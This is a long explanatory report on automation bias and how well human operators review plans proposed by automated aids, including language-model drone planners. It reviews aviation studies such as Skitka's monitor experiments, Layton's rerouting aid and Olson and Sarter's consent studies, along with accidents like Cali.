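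The students first trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz. Each then made two decisions from a table printed on paper, with missiles down the side and targets across the top. Numbers in the cells showed the time left to redirect each missile. In one decision, the table also had circles that ranked the three candidate missiles, with a black circle for the best match. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

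Students decided significantly faster with the circles, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The overall figure combines students who received right recommendations with students who received wrong ones, so a benefit to one group could hide harm to the other. Among students who had the circles, those with a wrong recommendation gave significantly more wrong answers than those with a right one (p = 0.024). Wrong recommendations didn't slow them down, so there is no sign that the conflict made them stop and think.

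This looks like a commission error, since the students had the information that contradicted the software. Complacency is an unlikely explanation, because each student saw only one recommendation in the test itself.

The students who received the extra intelligence may have had a harder problem, with or without the circles, and Cummings and Guerlain say that their test doesn't establish the cause. They also used a statistical test for paired answers from the same people, although the right and wrong recommendations seem to have gone to different students. They plot the numbers of right and wrong answers but don't state them in the text, so the study gives no exact error rate.

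Still, a drone operator can know something the planner doesn't. For example, the planner might propose a route over a park beside a bridge when the operator has heard that a school is holding a sports day there. Nothing on the maps rules the route out, so the operator has to challenge a finished plan using the one fact that makes it wrong. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the Navy's next prototype should find the missiles that could reach the target but not rank them. Applied to drones, this would mean software that shows all the permitted routes and leaves the choice to the operator. That's practical for three routes between two airports, but for a photo survey with thousands of possible flight lines, a person or a program has to propose one.

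### Accepting a fix during flight

NASA tested a different kind of recommendation in a simulated wildfire (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*). Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones that were mapping the fire and the firebreaks that bulldozers were cutting around it. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with an assistant and two without.

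Every trial included a problem. In the simpler scenario, one drone's battery drained too fast. In the more complex one, bad weather reduced visibility for all four drones. The pilot could choose a ready-made plan, such as sending drones back to base or giving one drone's route to another, and preview it before running it. The assistant scored the risk from 0 to 100 and, when the score reached 50, recommended a plan and selected it in the menu. Pilots could type "why" to get the reason.

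| Scenario | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Battery draining on one drone | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Poor visibility for all four drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the assistant, most pilots didn't notice the battery problem. Eight of the ten pilots acted on it only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in performance, and they describe the study as exploratory. The pilots who did act responded faster with the assistant, taking about 34 seconds instead of 67 when visibility dropped.

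The results are less reassuring about approval. Only half of the pilots previewed the recommended plan before running it. Those whose previews the researchers timed ran the plan an average of about 7.5 seconds after opening the preview. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendations in both scenarios, and the tenth acted before the assistant had recommended anything.

For "return to base", 7.5 seconds may be enough for the pilot to see that the right drones are selected and heading home. The researchers scripted the assistant's messages and report no wrong recommendations, so the pilots had no errors to catch. Approving a plan without examining it would have produced the same result as checking it first. The experiment suggests that half of the pilots wouldn't have looked at the preview if the assistant had recommended sending the wrong drone home, but it can't show how many of the other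 half would have noticed the mistake.

The study also didn't test what happens when the assistant fails to warn of a fault. A pilot who gets used to warnings may stop watching the batteries, and would then be worse off than without the assistant if it missed a fault. Several pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked, and one said its reminders made sure nothing got missed. The reminders help explain why the assistant was useful, but relying on them can also lead to omission errors, in which pilots overlook problems that the assistant doesn't flag.

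All of these experiments were done in simulators or on paper, and operators may behave differently when real aircraft are in the air. In their live flights, Ludwig and colleagues noticed that the operator reacted differently under real-time pressure than in simulation. They didn't measure how well anyone checked a plan, so they can't say whether people are more or less careful in real flights.

### Has anyone seeded errors in language-model drone plans?

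No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put known faults into language-model drone plans and counted how many of them operators caught. The closest recent work replaces the human reviewer with software. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes a checker for the mission programs that AeroGen writes. The checker first looks for syntax errors, commands that don't exist and missing parts of the mission, such as a delivery drone's return to the depot. If the code passes, it runs in a simulator, and a language model compares the recorded flight with the request and a description of the site. If the program fails either check, AeroGen gets an explanation and tries again, up to three times.

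Across five kinds of mission, 17 of 50 programs succeeded without the checker, and 44 of 50 (88%) succeeded when it checked both the code and the simulated flight. Checking only the code gave an average success rate of 44%, and checking only the simulated flight gave 56%.

The two checks catch different faults. A program can look correct and still send the drone into a building or leave a corner of the search area uncovered, which is visible only in the flight path. Human reviewers might also benefit from seeing both the program and the flight path, but Astu and colleagues didn't test any reviewers. If the program still fails after the third retry, the system refers it to a person, but the researchers didn't examine what that person does next. The referred requests are probably the hardest ones to judge.

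Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing technology. They could take a planner like LLM-CRF, add faults to some of its plans, such as a relay drone parked in the wrong place, leave the rest sound, and record every approval and rejection. The main difficulty is the number of reviews. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 80 faulty plans per display to distinguish a display with which operators catch 60% of faulty plans from one with which they catch 80%. With ten operators, each would have to review eight faulty plans per display. If one plan in ten were faulty, as with a fairly unreliable planner, each operator would review 80 plans for one display and 160 for two.

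Researchers could save time by putting mistakes in half of the plans, so that each operator reviewed only 16 plans per display. But an operator who finds a mistake in every second plan will probably search much harder than one who hasn't seen a mistake all month, so the experiment would probably overestimate how often operators catch mistakes in everyday flying.

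## How strong is automation bias among pilots?

In the 1990s, psychologists ran aviation experiments similar to the one missing from the drone literature. They gave people an automated aid, made it fail on purpose and recorded who noticed. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University led much of this work in collaboration with NASA, and called the pattern they found automation bias.

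### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During simulated flights, some automated functions failed without an alert, and a message falsely reported an engine fire. A real fire would normally show up on other instruments too, so pilots could check the message before acting on it.

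Pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after an indication of fire. When they justified the decision, they recalled several other indicators confirming the fire, but the simulator had shown none of them. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and reports that it also appeared in a later study of two-person crews. She gives no counts in that paper, so it shows that trained professionals can have such false memories but not how often they do.

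Mosier's explanation is that experience leads pilots to see what they expect to see. It's also possible that the pilots never looked and, when they had to give a reason, remembered evidence that wasn't there. A confirmation step that makes people look at the display might help if they otherwise wouldn't, but giving them longer to look won't help much if they see what they expect. Asking a drone operator after a crash whether they checked the altitude is a poor way to find out, because an operator who didn't check may sincerely remember doing so.

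In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots tended to show more automation bias, according to Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They also cite a 1994 experiment in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automation after it had failed. One plausible reason is that experienced pilots have seen the equipment work many times, while students have little history with it. But the 1998 result is a correlation, and experienced pilots may differ from newer ones in other ways, such as when they trained.

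The researchers also made some pilots accountable for how they used the automation, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable makes people careful. Imposed accountability worked better in later experiments with students.

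### Students with and without an aid

All the pilots in the 1998 study had automation, so the study can't show how many of the failures they would have noticed without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added a comparison without automation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target throughout, while watching a map and four gauges on the same screen. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student did not press a button.

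Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate. The monitor gave the right instruction for 88 events, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for six.

| What the monitor did | Events | Errors by students with the monitor | Errors by students without it |
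|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 6% | 18% |
| Gave no message | 6 | 41% | 3% |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 65% | No instruction to follow |
| All events | 100 | 11% | 16% |

On the six events when the monitor was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. These are omission errors, and a poor display can't explain the difference because both groups had the same gauges and map. Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy on these events for the students with the monitor, but an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%.

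Wrong instructions caused more errors. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none, and 18 followed at least five. In plan-review terms, these students detected about 35% of the wrong recommendations.

The monitor still improved overall performance, from about 84% of events handled correctly to 89%. The paper's abstract says that the students without the monitor did better, which is true for the events where the monitor failed but not across all 100 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) wrote that the gap should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. But based on this experiment, an airline that removed the monitor would expect more errors in total.

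Part of the monitor's advantage on ordinary events came from how the researchers scored them. For the 88 ordinary events, a student had to press the correct button. The monitor named that button, so it could help students who had noticed the event but might have pressed the wrong one. For the six silent events, any button counted, because the researchers wanted to know only whether the student had noticed. The gap between 3% and 41% is therefore purely a difference in noticing.

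The monitor raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points on events it handled well and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. By a rough estimate, people would do better without the monitor if it failed on more than about 20% of events. In the experiment it failed on 12%. If a mistake did four times as much harm when the monitor failed as it did otherwise, that threshold would fall to about 6%. These estimates assume that people would follow a less reliable monitor just as often, which they probably would not.

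### Not looking, or not believing

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a computer may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to distinguish these two cases by showing people the gauges and the computer's instruction at the same time.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner with smoke in the cabin. The flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and should be shut down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Before choosing, each student had to state correctly what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied between choices. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

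The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. Most students chose the more reliable source, and their choices split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Two similar studies, about a car with possible engine trouble and an overheating nuclear reactor, also found no such preference. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them.

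These scenarios were written questions, with no moving target and no time limit. They show that people can weigh a computer against a gauge when somebody sets out the conflict for them, but an operator looking at a drone plan has to find the conflict first. Failing to look is one cause of commission errors, but people can also check a contradicting reading and dismiss it, or look straight at it without taking it in. This last error may have happened to some of the pilots who remembered a fire that no instrument had shown.

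People in the car and reactor studies showed a different preference. When one source indicated a problem and the other indicated that nothing was wrong, they tended to act on the warning, whether it came from the computer or the gauges. But acting meant stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, which was also the cautious choice. Before a drone flight, approving the plan is the action and rejecting it is the cautious choice, so these studies can't predict whether a reviewer would favor action or caution.

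In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain both complacency and automation bias by how people distribute attention. In their model, how much attention a person gives to the underlying information depends on the person's attitudes and trust, the reliability of the aid, and the demands of the situation. Too little attention can lead the person to miss a failure when the aid is silent, or to follow bad advice when the aid is wrong.

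The model also contains a feedback loop. Since the aid is usually right, a person who doesn't check it usually suffers no harm and learns to check even less. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of the operator who has approved fifty good plans, each approval after a brief look strengthens the operator's belief that a brief look is enough.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when a manual task competes with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They concluded that automation bias also affects both groups, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Some later work suggests that specific kinds of training may help, but the finding about experts fits the results from the 1998 pilots. A company therefore can't assume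 that its most experienced drone pilot will be its best reviewer.

The competing task may matter less for commission errors. The students in the Tomahawk experiment had no other task, yet wrong recommendations still seemed to mislead them. If that effect is real, removing other tasks won't be enough to make people question a plan.

### Is it a bias at all?

The experiments may not show how pilots behave on real flights. The error rates in the table come from students who took part for course credit and were in no danger. They pressed buttons when a needle moved, which is far simpler than managing an airliner. The pilots had real expertise, but they were in a simulator too, and people might be more careful when a mistake could kill them.

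The monitor also failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than an airliner's fire-warning system does. People who see many failures have more reason to check, so the results probably understate automation bias in everyday use. Professional pilots also acted on a false warning, which is the best answer to the objection that the volunteers were students. The behavior isn't limited to inexperienced people, though the exact rates may be different for pilots.

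A more basic objection is that relying on a good aid may be sensible. Suppose a drone costs $2,000, the planner gets one plan in 1,000 wrong, and every wrong plan destroys the drone. A two-minute check that catches 60% of the wrong plans then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $1.20 per flight. If the operator's time costs $36 an hour, the check also costs $1.20, so skipping it is no worse than doing it. On this view, an operator who skips the check and loses a drone took a reasonable risk and was unlucky, but would look careless in an experiment that counts only the bad outcomes.

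Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often plans are wrong and how much harm a wrong plan could do. If one plan in ten is wrong, the same check saves $120. If a wrong plan could send the drone into a crowd, checking is worthwhile even when faults are very rare. The objection therefore shows that some reliance is reasonable, but not that any particular operator relies the right amount.

Skitka's data give two reasons to doubt that her students were making this kind of calculation. First, they thought on average that the monitor announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Someone who believes that an aid misses about one event in five has a good reason to watch the gauges. Second, they seem to have gained nothing on their other task by not watching. If they had been saving attention for the joystick, the students with the monitor should have kept their symbol closer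 to the target than those without it, but their tracking was not significantly better. They also did not report putting in less effort.

Neither point is decisive. The students gave their estimates at the end, after they had seen the monitor fail, and may have trusted it more at the start. They also may not have used the attention they saved for anything else. Students who made more errors were more likely to say that the monitor had relieved them of responsibility for watching, which suggests that they had left the job to it rather than judged at each event how likely it was to be right.

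Philosophers still disagree about how to describe this behavior. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a "cognitive heuristic account", in which people use the aid as a mental shortcut to save effort, whatever they think of it, and an "overtrust account", in which they believe the aid is better than it is. Telling operators how often the planner is wrong could correct overtrust, but it would have done little for Skitka's students, who already thought the monitor was worse than it was.

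The dispute about rationality matters less for a confirmation step than it first appears. The operator is there to catch faults that the planner missed. An operator who approves every plan because the planner is usually right may be acting sensibly as an individual, but catches no faults, so the company could get the same result without asking them. If checking isn't worth the operator's time, the company should drop the step or make checking quicker, rather than keep the step and count it as a safeguard.

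### What carries over to a preflight approval

An operator reviewing a drone plan has advantages over the people in these experiments. Skitka's students had ten seconds to notice a gauge while steering. The operator can reread the plan while the drone is still on the ground, and has nothing to steer. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, it should be weaker here than in a cockpit.

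But operators may not use the time they have, as the quick approvals in NASA's wildfire simulation suggest. An operator at a launch site may also be checking batteries, watching for pedestrians and talking to a client, which takes attention away from the plan. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots had to diagnose a problem in the aircraft. When the instruments contradicted each other, the pilots took longer and double-checked more. Under time pressure, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed less accurately. A waiting client could have a similar effect on a drone operator.

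Drone operators also usually have less to check against. The students could check the monitor against gauges that were guaranteed to be accurate, and the false fire warning could be checked against other engine instruments. An operator often has nothing comparable, because the map, the item list and the distance figure on the screen all come from the same mission file. If the model has picked the wrong bridge, all three will be based on the wrong bridge and will still agree with each other.

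The rates in the table therefore don't transfer directly to drone operators. An operator who misses an unmapped power line has not ignored any evidence on the screen. This is closer to the case where the monitor stayed silent, except that the student could still see the gauge. An operator can detect some drone faults only by looking from the launch site.

Operators can check a flight plan against some sources that don't depend on the planner. They know what they asked for and can often see the site. They can also use an official airspace chart and the terrain heights in a ground station's altitude profile. If the altitude at the bridge has the wrong reference, the profile shows the route underground, and the operator can notice the contradiction if the profile is open.

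A wrong setting can look right, so finding it may take more than a glance. Mosier gives the example of a 1992 accident near Strasbourg. The pilots of an Airbus A320 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered "−33" while the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times too fast at a typical approach speed. The aircraft hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. The crew had misread their own entry rather than followed a wrong recommendation, so this was not automation bias in the strict sense.

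Mosier argues that cockpit displays encourage this kind of mistake because they present data as pictures that people take in quickly, but the meaning depends on modes and numbers that need careful reading. Similarly, the meaning of a drone's altitude setting depends on the altitude reference, so a reviewer who checks that the altitude field is set to 60, as requested, can still approve a flight into the ground.

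## How well do pilots check a flight plan they are offered?

Skitka's students watched gauges, but airline pilots judge routes, as drone operators do. Researchers have tested how well pilots judge routes that a computer proposes. In the early 1990s, a team based at Ohio State University built a program that helped pilots find a way around bad weather, and varied how early the program suggested its own route. Later in the decade, two other researchers asked pilots to accept or refuse instructions that contained a hidden problem.

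### Three versions of a rerouting aid

An airliner rarely follows its original flight plan, because storms, traffic or a sick passenger can force a change on the way. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested the Flight Planning Testbed, a program for making such changes. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen listed the altitude and turbulence for every leg of the route, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. A drone operator's ground station has much the same tools, a map and a list of mission items.

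Thirty airline pilots took part, ten with each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot clicked from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one. By default this route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The pilot could still sketch routes or change the limits.

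The automatic version most resembles a language-model planner because it shows a finished plan before the person has thought about the problem. But the researchers told these pilots they could accept either route or develop their own, and gave them the tools to do so. A drone operator who dislikes a plan may only be able to reject it and rephrase the request.

The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the program and then worked through the same four cases, thinking aloud.

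### A poor route between two storms

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, two minutes after takeoff. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The pilot could go around them to the west or the east. The eastern route ran between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of one of them. Summer thunderstorms in Texas grow quickly, so the two might have merged while the aircraft was between them.

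The computer recommended the eastern route because it treated the forecast as certain. The gap was open on the forecast map, so the route met the default limits. The researchers based this case on real weather data and chose it to see whether pilots would use their own knowledge of forecasts to reject the recommendation.

| Version | Took the poor eastern route | Took another route |
|---|---|---|
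| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the constraints version, the computer offered the eastern route only to pilots who asked for no turbulence and no precipitation, and the western route to those who allowed a little of each. The figure for that version therefore depends partly on what the pilots asked for.

In a report to NASA on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but this compares four pilots with one. A gap at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time even if the suggestion made no difference, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. Smith, McCoy and colleagues also conclude that the design induced 40% of the pilots to select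 a poor plan. But one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion, so the computer can account for only about 30 percentage points.

Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version detected the one faulty plan, a detection rate of 60%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88% (at 95% confidence).

The first case is stronger evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots choose. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland, Oregon, to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all 30 pilots went around it to the north. In each of the two versions where the computer could propose a route, nine of ten pilots took the one it proposed. Of the ten who sketched their own route, only two chose that one, and six stayed farther from the storm. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.004). All of these routes were reasonable, though, so the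 evidence of harm comes only from the third case.

### Why the pilots accepted it

The pilots' spoken comments suggest a reason for the difference in the first case. When a pilot who was sketching reached a navigation point north of the storm, he zoomed in on the map to pick the next leg. The shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, and several pilots then wondered what would happen if the storm moved. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

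Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions never looked closely at that choice. They viewed the computer's route on the national map and judged it acceptable. One asked the computer for a route, saw that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. Layton and colleagues found no sign that he had considered that the forecast might be wrong.

Similarly, a drone operator who places waypoints by hand has a reason to look at the terrain. Putting waypoint 4 beyond a row of trees requires noticing the trees, but an operator who receives six finished waypoints sees only a line across a map.

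In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the constraints version. Four of the pilots with the automatic version accepted the poor route, so at least three of them must have examined an alternative.

Several pilots compared the computer's eastern route with a western one and rejected the western route because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then went back to the computer's route by default. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects, which means discarding an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing all its advantages and disadvantages.

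The computer's route was bound to do well in this comparison. The computer had picked it because the forecast showed no turbulence there, so a pilot who checked for turbulence was repeating the computer's test. The same could happen with a drone planner that looks for the shortest path. If the operator compares two routes by distance, the planner's route will always look better, even if it crosses a school playground.

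One pilot who accepted the eastern route said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western one. The sketching pilot who had chosen the eastern route on his own said the same. Both could recognize the better route, but hadn't done so while working through the options one at a time.

The pilots' use of the displays would not have shown any of this. All 30 opened the weather radar in the third case, and the researchers found no clear differences between the versions in what information pilots looked at. A drone company that logs whether its operators opened the altitude chart would learn who had not checked it, but not whether the others had considered the right question.

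Spoken comments are imperfect evidence, since a pilot can consider a risk without mentioning it. Layton and colleagues also came up with their explanation for the first case after seeing the results. They had expected that pilots with the automatic version might neglect uncertainty, but had not realized that this would matter in that case. They remark that, as designers, they had made the same oversight as those pilots.

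Layton's team found no relationship between flying experience and performance, but its groups were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Among the pilots who received the false fire warning, more experienced ones had tended to show more automation bias.

### When the suggestion helped

The computer's suggestions also prevented mistakes. In the second case, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern gap looked easier, but the wind there was against the aircraft. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind display. With the other two versions, 19 of 20 pilots went north.

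Without suggestions, pilots also found it harder to search through the many possible routes. In the third case, one pilot who sketched a route flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Drone operators who draw every route themselves would probably make similar mistakes, and drones have much less energy to spare.

These mistakes were mostly about fuel and time, but the poor suggestion led pilots toward severe thunderstorms. An average score across the four cases would not show that difference.

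The fourth case had no agreed answer. The flight was from Albuquerque to New Orleans, with a single storm near Dallas. Passing north of the storm saved about three minutes and 167 kg of fuel, but the storm was drifting northeast, and pilots usually prefer to pass upwind. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route at a changed altitude. When experienced pilots disagree this much, a researcher can't count a rejection of the northern route as either a detection or a false rejection. Researchers who seed drone plans with errors of judgment, such as flying a little too close to a building, have the same problem and would need several experts to agree on the errors beforehand.

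A later report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, so in one respect they are closer to drone operators than pilots are. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the two groups. They found that a suggestion made while people were still working out the problem affected how they assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

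Repeating the experiment with different people makes it less likely that the effect was specific to pilots. But the repeat used the same four cases, so it didn't test any new kinds of faulty plan.

### Consenting to an instruction with a hidden problem

Layton's pilots saw a storm on the map from the start, so they knew to look for problems. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter studied a less obvious kind of fault. Their pilots received instructions from air traffic control, called clearances, as data link messages sent directly to the cockpit. The aircraft's automation proposed to carry out each clearance, and the pilot decided whether to allow it. This arrangement is a form of management by consent.

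*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may contradict a regulation or another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way. The table applies these categories to the bridge flight.

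| Conflict | Example with a drone planner |
|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The operator asks for a route through closed airspace |
| Goal: impossible | The operator asks for 40 minutes of filming from a drone that can fly for 25 |
| Implementation: does less | The plan reaches the bridge but has no photo command |
| Implementation: does more | The operator moves the landing point, and the planner also resets the camera altitude |
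| Implementation: unexpected manner | The plan photographs the bridge from the east side |

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports an experiment in which thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so did not refuse or correct what the automation proposed. They did worse under time pressure and especially badly on implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. The experiment also compared text with graphic displays, but the abstract attributes the difficulties to poor feedback from the automation in general and to pilots' trouble predicting what it would do next.

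Implementation conflicts are the most important kind of conflict for language-model planners. When a model turns a correct request into the wrong waypoints, the operator agrees with the goal, and the fault is only in the mission file. To find it, the operator needs a clear idea of what a correct file would look like. Olson and Sarter's pilots had difficulty detecting such conflicts even in an aircraft they were qualified to fly, and many users of a language-model planner will never have built a mission file by hand.

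The finding about automation that does more than expected also has a plausible explanation. In a review for the Air Force, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes how pilots of highly automated aircraft stop scanning all their instruments and check only the ones where they expect a change. In his example, a pilot enters a late change of runway, and some flight management computers (which store and fly the route) delete the altitude restrictions for the approach, on the assumption that the aircraft will now arrive from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots often don't check for the deletion, because they asked only for a different runway.

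Language models make this easy to reproduce. Suppose an operator approves a plan and then types "land in the north car park instead". If the model rewrites the whole file, the new version may have the right landing point but a camera altitude of 30 m instead of 60 m. The operator looks at the car park, sees the marker in the right place and confirms.

Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The detection rate for this kind of error is the share of reviewers who open the right display multiplied by the share of those who then notice the error. For example, if 60% of drone operators opened the item list and 75% of them noticed the wrong altitude, the detection rate would be 45%.

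Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment with the 757 pilots. One system it tested loaded each clearance into the aircraft's computers without the pilot having to type it. Pilots with this system knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, some reacted late or tried to diagnose a faulty autopilot.

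Typing the altitude had apparently worked as a check, although nobody had designed it as one. Sketching a route leg by leg did the same for Layton's pilots. People want language-model planners because they remove both kinds of work, but a confirmation step would then have to get pilots to give the plan the attention that the work used to require.

Because every descent contained a conflict, the pilots were probably more alert than on ordinary flights, where nearly all clearances are sound. But they also had to fly the descent while they read, which a drone operator checking a plan before takeoff doesn't have to do.

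Olson's dissertation (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reaches the same overall conclusion, that pilots often could not detect the conflicts and so did not make informed decisions. It covers the same factors and comes from the same period, so it is probably not a separate confirmation.

### One letter on the approach to Cali

In 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, was approaching Cali, Colombia, when the crew unexpectedly accepted a straight-in approach to the south. According to Olson's review, the new approach left the pilots little time to prepare. They were cleared directly to a point called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight management computer. In the computer's data, R stood for a different radio beacon, near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction from the landing.

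The computer accepted the entry, and the aircraft began a turn of nearly 180 degrees while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realize that they were flying the wrong way. They were also unsure of their position, which Olson attributes partly to the automation, because it had removed some navigation information from the displays when the crew changed the waypoint. They didn't know how close the rising ground was, and the aircraft struck it.

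The crew had the right goal but the wrong route in the computer, as in an implementation conflict. However, the crew made the entry error themselves, as at Strasbourg, so Cali is a poor example of automation bias. It shows how an unsuitable waypoint can enter a flight plan when nobody compares it in time with the intended place.

A language-model planner can make the same mistake on its own when it looks up a name. If a county has two places called Mill Bridge and the map service returns the wrong one, the plan summary will still read "fly to Mill Bridge", as the operator asked. A clarifying question, like those in Fang and colleagues' system, would help only if both places were in the planner's data.

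The direction and distance were the obvious clues to the error at Cali. Rozo lay ahead, near the airport, and the new course led back the way the aircraft had come. A drone operator could make the same comparison on a map in a second or two if the map shows the launch point, the site and the new route together. If the preview zooms in to fit the planned route, a flight to the wrong Mill Bridge will fill the screen just as a flight to the right one would.

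At Cali, the display lost information just when the crew most needed it to check the change. Some drone software could do something similar by erasing the old route when it draws a new one. The operator would then have to remember the approved plan to see what had changed.

The crew had very little time to catch the error, but a mistake can also be hard to catch when its effects are delayed. Olson writes that navigation data entered before an aircraft leaves the gate may not affect the flight until hours later, when nobody is thinking about them. He says a mistake in such data may have caused a Korean Air Lines flight to stray into Soviet airspace in 1983, where it was shot down. Drone flights are shorter, but a wrong altitude in the fourteenth of 20 items can be harmless for most of the flight. An operator who watches the first few waypoints go well still doesn't know whether that item is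 correct.

### Newer aids for pilots and dispatchers

Recent research has returned to the question of when a computer should offer its answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) deals with diversions, in which weather, a technical failure or a medical emergency keeps a flight from reaching its destination and the pilots must choose another airport. Diversions are costly and disruptive but rare, so pilots get little practice in making these decisions and would get just as little in judging a computer's proposals.

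The work contrasts "backward" with "forward" support. With backward support, the system names an airport and the pilot then decides whether the facts justify that choice. With forward support, the system helps the pilot collect and compare the facts as the situation develops, and the pilot uses them to reach an answer. In these terms, Layton's automatic version gave backward support and the sketching version was closer to forward support. The results suggest that both kinds may have drawbacks, since the automatic version was associated with less thought about uncertainty and the sketching version with routes that wasted fuel.

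A language-model planner that presents a finished mission gives backward support. A forward alternative for the bridge flight might show the terrain, restricted airspace and wind while the operator is still describing the job, so that the operator has some idea of a safe route before seeing the planner's. This takes more effort from the operator, and people who choose a planner to avoid thinking about airspace may not welcome it.

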